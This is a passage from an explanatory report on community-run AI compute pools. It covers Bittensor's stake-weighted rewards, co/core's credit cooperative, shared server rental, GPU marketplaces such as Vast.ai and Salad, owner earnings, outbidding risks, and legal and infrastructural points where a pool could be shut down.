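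Income also tracked stake more closely than it tracked quality. For miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 with validators' trust in their work. (A correlation of 1 means two things rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no such relationship.) Lui and Sun conclude that the network rewards wealth more than performance.

Successful miners can leave their earnings staked, so high rewards may cause high stakes as well as result from them. The 90 percent figure counts miners and validators together. Among validators alone, the top 1 percent held a median of 66 percent, and some of that stake may have been entrusted to them by others. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, and their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides tokens among subnets.

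Validators can also game the payment rules. They earn more when they agree with the median, so a lazy validator can copy the others' scores without examining any work. Lui and Sun propose paying more for performance and capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. The cap would make takeovers harder, but a rich holder might get around it by dividing the stake among several wallets.

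Token payments have attracted real capacity. In MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action*, an interviewer credits one subnet, Chutes, with processing more than 9.1 trillion tokens for 400,000 users. DeepInfra, by its own figures, processes that many in about two weeks, but the total is far more than any volunteer AI network in this comparison has processed. Mark Basa, whose company tracks the subnets, says in the same interview that some have received millions in new tokens "and built very little".

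In 2026 the network lost Covenant AI, one of its most prominent contributors and the group that trained Covenant-72B. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of exercising far more control than the public believed. The alleged measures included suspending payments to Covenant's subnets and selling tokens to put pressure on the group. No independent party had confirmed the claims at the time. TAO fell by about 18 percent because of the dispute, which reduced the value of every contributor's pay.

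### co/core: one token in, one token out

In June 2026 Graze, a small company that makes software for the social network Bluesky, launched co/core, a cooperative whose members run open models for each other on computers they already own. Its founders wanted to know whether a pool could keep a record of who did what work for whom that no single owner could switch off or reprice.

A request passes through these steps:

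1. A new member receives 1 million tokens of credit. One unit of credit pays for roughly one token of text.
2. The member sends a job, and another member's computer runs it.
3. Both sides sign a receipt, which goes into a public record. The prompt and the answer stay out of it.
4. The exchange, the service that keeps the accounts, debits the requester. For a job of 100,000 tokens, the machine's owner receives 95,000 and co/core holds 5,000.
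5. At the end of the month co/core distributes what it has held among the active users as a dividend.

Graze borrowed most of the design. The credit follows Sardex, a network of Sardinian businesses that trade with one another on account, and WIR, a Swiss cooperative bank founded in 1934. The dividend comes from the Rochdale cooperative, an English shop that returned part of its profits to members in proportion to their spending.

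CoCore's receipts are its most original part, and they belong to the members. Silicon Florist's *Another swing at collaborative compute comes in the form of CoCore* points out that a rival exchange could read the same records and settle accounts differently, so members who disliked how Graze ran the exchange could leave without losing their history. A signed receipt proves only that two accounts agreed that a job took place, not that the machine's owner ran the right model.

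The credit system has weak points. If every token costs one unit, owners will prefer to serve small models, which produce tokens quickly, while users will ask for large ones. AI Horde avoids this by charging for predicted computing time. Someone could open 100 accounts and collect 100 million free tokens, about what a busy RTX 5090 generates in 17 hours. Graze's launch post describes the dividend as going to all active users. If each received an equal share, fake accounts would be rewarded every month. A dividend in proportion to use, as at Rochdale, would give 100 small accounts no more than one large account with the same total use.

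Members who mostly lend, by contrast, can build up credit they have little use for. If 1,000 newcomers spend their starting credit and leave, owners end up with 950 million units of credit that they can spend only on other people's machines. An owner with a good graphics card rarely needs those machines. Businesses in Sardex can spend their credit on plumbing, printing or food, but co/core members can spend theirs only on more tokens.

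Graze calls the project an experiment "held together with tape" and tells people not to use it for confidential work. At launch the whole network depended on one exchange. The announcement gives no number of users, machines or tokens. It lists only the signs of success Graze was looking for, such as use on many consecutive days and servers that the community keeps running. CPUsage, an earlier startup from Portland, Oregon, also tried to sell people's idle computing power and ran out of money in 2014.

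### Sharing the rent of one server

Some groups split the rent of one data-centre server instead of pooling their home computers. A subscription service may recruit the members and charge them only once enough have joined to cover the cost.

Suppose 400 people pay $40 a month each, or $16,000 in total, for a server that can generate 3,000 tokens per second with a large open model. If the pool guarantees each member 20 tokens per second, it can serve 150 people at once at that speed. It relies on the other 250 being asleep, at work or reading their last answer. If all 400 send a request together, each gets 7.5 tokens per second.

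Serving software divides its capacity among requests, not people, so one heavy user can slow down everyone else. Engineers call such a user a noisy neighbour. If 149 members each have one request running and another member starts 150 for a coding agent, each of the 149 drops from 20 tokens per second to 10, and one person uses half of the server.

The group should let anyone use spare capacity and, when a queue forms, serve whoever has used least that day. This works better than limiting everyone to a few requests at once, which would leave the server mostly idle overnight even when one member had useful work for it. The group has to count prompts and memory as well as output when measuring use, because a very long conversation takes up memory that several short ones could have shared.

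Flat fees also tend to drive away light users. A member who generates 2 million tokens a month pays $20 per million and has good reason to leave and pay by the token elsewhere, while a heavy user running a coding agent stays. Members in different time zones would help fill the quiet hours, but even if the group kept the server busy every second of the month, its average cost would be about $2.06 per million tokens. That is roughly four times the 52 cents that DeepSeek's 2025 figures imply for its own service. Renting in a group therefore makes more sense for people who want control over the model or their data than for people who want cheap tokens.

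### GAD eG, a cooperative that lasted 52 years

*The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*, a platform.coop post by the researcher Tara Merk, describes GAD eG, a large German computing cooperative that ran data centres for cooperative banks from 1963 to 2015. The cooperative grew over five decades in a heavily regulated industry.

Merk (2026), in *Cooperative Data Centers*, studied why the banks joined the cooperative and why it ended. They joined for efficiency, shared risk, and legal and financial advantages, and because they trusted the cooperative culture around them. The model became fragile as costs rose and the market consolidated. Cooperatives under such pressure can drift towards demutualization, meaning they become shareholder-owned companies. Merk had set out in an earlier post to show that cooperative data centres are viable and can grow, but the finished report concludes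 that they work only with stable financing, concrete benefits and governance that survives growth.

GAD merged with its competitor Fiducia in 2015 to form Fiducia & GAD IT AG, a joint-stock company. According to LWL, a regional authority in Westphalia, the new company still worked mainly for cooperative banks but also served private banks and other firms. The original customers therefore kept their data centres, but the form of ownership changed. Shareholders in a joint-stock company normally vote by the number of shares they own, while members of a cooperative traditionally have one vote each.

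An AI cooperative would face the same pressure sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the world's data-centre computing power tripled in 2025, so a cooperative would have had to triple its own to keep its share. Members can pay for such an expansion themselves, borrow, or bring in investors, who will want returns and votes.

GAD's members were also easier to organise than households, because they were banks that needed similar software, had money to invest and had to process accounts every day. A group of universities that each want the same model for their students would resemble them, unlike several thousand gamers.

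Scholz and Tortorici, in *Cooperative AI?*, find the same drift elsewhere. Several cooperative banks that began as radical alternatives came to closely resemble their commercial rivals, and managers tend to take over decisions as cooperatives grow. They also warn that joining can be expensive, since a bus cooperative may require each member to own a bus. Similarly, a pool that gave votes only to people with a 16 GB graphics card would exclude most PC owners. Scholz and Tortorici favour hybrids in which public institutions and cooperatives share control.

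Another option is to give the vote to users instead of hardware owners. Anyone who buys a service from Nubo, a Belgian email and cloud storage cooperative, becomes a member and can take part in its decisions (Rice, 2025, *A Future Vision of Data Centres*).

### Ostrom's conditions

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries without selling them or handing them to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let families send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Each family's use depended on what it could supply, much as the credit a member earns in a computing pool limits what they can spend.

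Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting systems tended to have in common. The right-hand column applies them to an AI pool.

| Condition | In an AI pool |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The pool knows who its members are and which machines belong to it |
| Rules that suit the resource and match use to contribution | Charges reflect computing time and are higher at busy hours |
| Users can change the rules | Members vote on prices, models and priorities |
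| Monitoring | Members can see how much each account supplies and uses |
| Penalties that start small | A slower queue comes first, then a lower quota, then expulsion |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A named panel can quickly reverse a wrong accusation |
| Governments accept the group's right to organise | The pool has a legal form that permits it to offer AI services |
| Large systems built from small groups | Local pools set their own rules and lend each other spare capacity |

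Open networks struggle most with defining who is a member. One vote per person is meaningless if one person can have 100 accounts. Allocating votes by stake avoids that problem but gives control to the largest holders, as in many of Bittensor's subnets. The operators of a university pool know who its members are. AI Horde deliberately leaves membership mostly open and protects contributors by giving them priority in the queue.

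Pools need a way to settle disputes because checks on strangers' answers sometimes flag honest machines. Starting with small penalties makes these mistakes easier to correct. It also suits pools that take no deposits, where organisers have nothing to deduct a fine from.

Two differences limit the comparison. Unlike herders sharing a pasture, a pool's members can withdraw the resource itself by switching off their computers, so harsh rules may hurt the pool more than the offender. Ostrom also concentrated on groups of about 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource, whereas matching the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025 would take many millions of home PCs, whose owners could mostly buy tokens elsewhere. Her last condition offers the best hope for a larger pool, because a federation of a thousand university or city pools might keep each one within that range.

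### Models, queues and refusals

A pool has to choose which models to load, because they fill its memory. In a small pool, offering more models reduces the work each card can do. If members have 64 requests in progress for one model of about 8 billion parameters, a single RTX 5090 can process them all at 1,683 tokens per second. If the requests are split evenly among four models of that size, each on its own card, each card produces 889 tokens per second, about half as much. Fewer models are probably enough for most people, since two accounted for most of the use of the Swiss researchers' OpenTela network. A pool could vote on two or three shared models and let individual owners offer others on their own machines.

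Deciding whose jobs run first is harder, because any rule favours somebody. Ranking by contribution favours people with good hardware, as charging more at peak times does people with money. After a flood, a hospital whose usual provider is down might need urgent translations but have neither credit with the pool nor a budget. One solution is to reserve a tenth of the capacity for purposes that members approve in advance, and to let ordinary jobs use it until an emergency arises. Somebody still needs the authority to declare an emergency, and members need a way to review that decision afterwards.

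Owners may also want their own exceptions. Haidra's *AI Horde Worker*, the software that runs on contributors' machines, lets an owner list users whose jobs go first. This makes lending a computer more attractive, since the owner's friends keep their access, but it weakens any common queue rule.

A pool might refuse to support paid services that companies build on volunteers' computers. When people asked whether to allow these, AI Horde's founder, dbzer0, kept access unrestricted. He writes in *What About Paid Services on Top of the AI Horde?* that anyone who disagrees may run a separate Horde under other rules. Open software makes that possible, but the dissenters would also have to persuade volunteers to move their machines.

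Refusing harmful requests is a separate problem. A pool can't stop someone with their own graphics card from using an open-weight model to write a fraudulent email, but by refusing, it can deny them the computing power to write a million. Refusal also protects the owners of the pool's machines, which would otherwise produce the harmful text or images.

Processing prompts in a sealed part of the chip is the best protection for a user's medical questions, but it also stops the chip's owner from noticing requests for help with a crime, so the pool can't easily refuse them. The pool could run a filter inside the sealed part, but members would have to agree on the filter and trust whoever updates it.

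When harm occurs, investigators may look at the user, the machine's owner or whoever runs the network, and the owner is often the easiest to find. Volunteers who run exit points for the Tor anonymity network have faced police attention over strangers' traffic because it appeared to come from their addresses. Signed receipts like co/core's could help an owner show whose job the machine was doing, though a public record of them also reveals who uses the pool and how often.

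A registered cooperative is better able to take responsibility than a loose network. It can write terms of use, buy insurance and answer in court, and its members usually risk only the money they put in. A household that joins an open network that has no legal entity may have to deal with a complaint alone.

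## GPU marketplaces, and who can outbid or shut off a pool

A group that doesn't want to found a cooperative or recruit volunteers can rent strangers' chips on a GPU marketplace. The company running the marketplace handles payments and complaints, so the chips' owners are less exposed than in a network with no legal entity. But anyone with more money can outbid the group for the chips, and the company can close the group's account.

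### From listing to payment

On Vast.ai, owners set their own prices and renters choose among them. A rental goes through these steps:

1. The owner opens an account, passes an identity check, signs a hosting agreement and installs Vast.ai's software, according to the company's guide *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*.
2. The owner sets an hourly price and a maximum rental period. Vast.ai adds a speed score and a reliability score, which starts at 60 percent and rises as the machine proves dependable.
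3. A renter filters the offers by card, memory, location or price and accepts one.
4. The renter's program runs on the owner's machine, usually in a container, an environment that keeps it away from the owner's files.
5. Vast.ai charges the renter by the second, plus storage, and credits the owner.

On Vast.ai, renters who pay the fixed on-demand price keep the machine until the agreed period ends. They can instead bid for an interruptible rental, which costs 50 to 80 percent less, but Vast.ai stops their program when somebody outbids them. A pool built on interruptible rentals could lose a machine while it is generating an answer.

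Salad, a company in Utah, hides these choices from owners, who just install a Windows app. Salad assigns jobs to their PCs according to the priority each customer has paid for. According to Salad's *The orchestration cloud*, each job runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. If anything on the PC tries to look inside, Salad's software destroys the virtual machine and blacklists the PC. Salad advises against using its home PCs for jobs that need delays below 10 milliseconds or a guarantee of where the data stays.

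Customers know little about whose machine they are using. Nanos, Nishball and Patel noted in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, an independent review of GPU providers, that Vast.ai shows a data centre's country but not the name of the company behind it. They put Vast.ai in the lowest category they still recommend.

### Supply and prices

Vast.ai advertises more than 20,000 GPUs and over 40 data centres. Salad claims about 16,000 active GPUs a day, nearly all in home PCs, although Tom's Hardware reported 60,000 in September. Almost all the capacity on a third marketplace, Lium, is in data centres, according to the listing site MiningBoard. Nobody appears to have independently counted how much of the total supply comes from homes.

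Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, recorded Vast.ai's hourly prices on 31 May 2026.

| Card | Lowest offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 | $0.34 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.40 | $0.94 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| A100 | $0.67 | $1.14 |
| H100 | $1.47 | $4.18 |

The median rental price of an RTX 5090 is more than twice the 56 cents an hour that Chen and colleagues assumed. At $1.20 an hour, even a card that produces 1,683 tokens per second costs 20 cents per million tokens, more than the 16.5 cents Darkbloom charges for a million tokens of output from Gemma 4 26B.

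These are asking prices, and renters may pay less. In mid-October, renters of H100s were paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Wong's *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) also found that leaving the cheapest groups of Vast.ai listings out of a daily price index shifted it by about 8 percent on average.

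Since January, the rent for an H100 has risen 35 percent and for an H200 160 percent, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

### What the owner of a gaming PC earns

In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported on Far Labs and Evolving Edge, two start-ups that use idle PCs. Far Labs was about to launch and promised delays of 100 milliseconds or less, while Evolving Edge was already running an open trial. Far Labs estimates that there are 3 billion idle GPUs worldwide, according to HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI*. Peddie forecasts the same number for all PCs in 2029, including basic built-in processors.

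Tom's Hardware called the start-ups' profitability unproven. Xataka's *La industria de la IA ha hecho que tu PC sea más* recounts that the site looked at Salad's record because neither company had said what it would pay. In 2021, when Salad's network was mining cryptocurrency, owners received about 14 cents of every dollar their PCs earned. Electricity for an RTX 4090 running around the clock costs $40 to $50 a month, not counting the rest of the PC.

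SMARTmania's *Vaše PC může v noci brigádničit pro AI*, a Czech article from November, uses the average rates Salad publishes to calculate an owner's income from a PC running day and night for 30 days. Its table converts the figures at an assumed 21 koruna to the dollar and includes a column for American electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | RTX 4070 | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Power drawn by the whole PC | 300 watts | 550 watts |
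| Salad's payment | $43 | $213 |
| Left after Czech electricity | −$29 | $81 |
| Left after American electricity | $6 | $145 |

An owner who needs the PC for six hours a day would lose a quarter of these amounts. Salad also warns on its *Network Monitor* of gaps between jobs when more owners are waiting than there are jobs. Since 2018, Salad has paid the owners of more than 450,000 cards just over $7 million, an average of about $16 per card. Most owners evidently didn't stay long or didn't get much work.

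Owners who sell tokens instead of hours can lose income when data centres become cheaper to run. In October, Darkbloom told the owners of Macs on its network to expect lower income because data centre costs had fallen so much. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* put the median income of the network's top 50 earners at about $160 a month. It estimated that this could fall to $37, or $1.23 a day, if Darkbloom's prices dropped by the same 77 percent as Anthropic's. That estimate is rough because Darkbloom sells open models. But Darkbloom also gets most of its business from OpenRouter, which now favours faster machines.

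Rents have therefore risen while the price of tokens has fallen. The owner of a good card has more and more reason to rent it to the highest bidder instead of running a pool's model on it.

### Renting the whole market for a month

A bidding war of this kind broke out on Vast.ai in May 2026. Pearl, a cryptocurrency, pays people to multiply matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models. Within two weeks of the release of its mining software, the share of Vast.ai's budget cards in use rose from 57 to 94 percent and their rents rose by 38 percent. Basu estimates that miners took about 740 of roughly 2,000 such machines. Rents for data-centre chips rose by 15 percent over the same period, so Pearl perhaps caused 23 points of the rise for budget cards. A pool whose budget had covered 400 of these cards could now rent only 290.

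A company with a large fleet that wanted to rent every card on Vast.ai and Salad, about 36,000, for 30 days would pay $31 million at $1.20 an hour each, or $93 million if its own bidding tripled the price. At their 2025 rate, the five largest technology companies spend $93 million on data centres about every two hours.

The company would gain very little computing power from this. Even if every card were an RTX 5090, together they would have the memory bandwidth of about 19,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. A company would do this only to hurt its competitors or because it couldn't get chips anywhere else. Ordinary demand for chips may do the same damage unintentionally. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported early this year that on-demand GPUs had sold out.

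Higher rents would also attract more cards. At triple Salad's current rate, the Czech owner of an RTX 4070 would make money, and there are far more cards of that class than of the top models. To keep every suitable home card from a pool, the company would have to keep renting more as new owners joined. Renting the 36 million cards in the middle estimate of household hardware at 20 cents an hour would cost $5.2 billion a month. That would hurt even the largest companies, but it would happen only if millions of owners listed their cards quickly. In Pearl's case, new listings didn't come fast enough to prevent the rise in rents.

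Pearl is also the best evidence that paying GPU owners can build a large pool. Going by the speeds Basu lists, its whole network was doing Pearl's kind of arithmetic as fast as about 40,000 H100s could, which makes it roughly the size of Folding@home at its peak. All 8,012 machines that Basu examined could have run AI models, but the main mining program apparently contained no code for doing so, and adding it would have cut miners' income by an estimated 10 to 30 percent. Owners who join an AI pool for the income will leave when other work pays more.

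Rented capacity is therefore a poor counterweight, because richer buyers can outbid the pool for it. A cooperative that owns its machines and bars outside buyers avoids this problem, though it still competes with large companies for new chips. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026. Large firms can protect themselves with long-term supply agreements.

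### Where a pool can be stopped

Most paid networks depend on a central scheduler. Far Labs routes all its traffic through its own control system, and Salad decides which PC gets which job. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a licence just to run an open-weight model, but a court can order an operator to stop a service that breaks another law. China requires many public AI services to register before they launch.

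Payments are the next weak point. Far Labs pays by bank transfer or in USDT, a digital dollar whose issuer can freeze any holder's balance. In the EU, companies that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money need authorisation. American law has treated a payment system's code differently from the people behind it. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury couldn't sanction code that nobody owns or controls, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. A jury still convicted one of its developers of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

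New members also need somewhere to download the model. American copyright law protects a website from damages for its users' uploads only if it removes disputed files after a valid notice, and EU law requires hosts to act on reports of illegal content. Courts haven't settled whether copyright covers model weights. Meta sent takedown notices to websites after somebody leaked its LLaMA model through BitTorrent in 2023, but copies kept circulating.

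Home internet contracts can forbid customers from running models for other people. Comcast's terms for American households have long barred running servers for outsiders. A federal appeals court struck down the national net-neutrality rules in January 2025, so an owner whose provider objects has little protection in most states. In the EU, a 2015 regulation gives customers the right to provide services over their connections. Providers are unlikely to notice a PC that runs a whole model and sends a few kilobytes per answer, but they can easily spot a chain of homes that fills its links all day.

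Rules requiring identity checks on customers would affect marketplaces more than pools. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule by mid-2025. The proposal covered services on which customers run software they choose, so it would probably apply to Vast.ai but not to a pool that only answers prompts. American sanctions law already forbids both from serving people on the Treasury's blacklist.

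Export rules limit who can own the hardware. Since late 2023, American companies have needed a licence to ship even an RTX 4090 to China. The rules mostly cover the chips themselves, so a person in China can often use one remotely. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act to change this, but it was not law at the start of 2026.

Dispersed owners have the clearest advantage in electricity supply. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator cut off new data centres and other users of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. Pearl's network drew an estimated 112 megawatts, but no single home used enough to stand out. Governments can still ban the activity itself, as Kosovo did with cryptocurrency mining during a power shortage in 2022, when police seized machines.

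### Does spreading out make seizure slow?

Older networks lend some support to Brukhman's argument that a swarm is harder to seize than a data centre. The music-sharing service Napster kept a central index of its users' files and shut down in 2001 after American courts ordered it to block copyrighted songs. BitTorrent, which needs no central index, has outlasted many lawsuits and police raids against websites that list its files.

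Bitcoin survived China's ban on mining in mid-2021, even though close to half of the world's Bitcoin mining was there. The network's computing power fell by about half within two months and recovered around the end of the year, mostly because miners moved abroad. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that by early 2022 miners still in China were again supplying about a fifth of the total.

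A shock like that would be harder for an AI pool to survive. Bitcoin miners could ship their machines to Kazakhstan or Texas and resume the same work, but gamers won't move abroad to stay in a pool. People also won't wait six months for a translation, so many would switch to a commercial service and might not return. Dispersion keeps a single raid from shutting down the whole pool, as long as the machines can find each other and fetch the weights, and their owners can get paid, without any one company's help.

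Researchers could help settle the dispute by repeating Pearl's shock on purpose. They would rent 740 RTX 3090s on Vast.ai for a month, which would cost about $180,000, and record how much other renters' prices rose, how many new home cards appeared and how many tokens an AI pool on the same marketplace still produced. If supply grew enough within the month to bring prices back down, outbidding would be a much weaker threat than it looks.

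To test the risk of a shutdown, a pool's organisers could switch off their own scheduler, payment system and download site for a week each, and count how many requests the members' machines still answered. On networks like Salad's, the number would presumably fall to almost zero without the scheduler. If a pool kept answering most requests through all three weeks, that would be good evidence that no single company or court could quickly shut it down.
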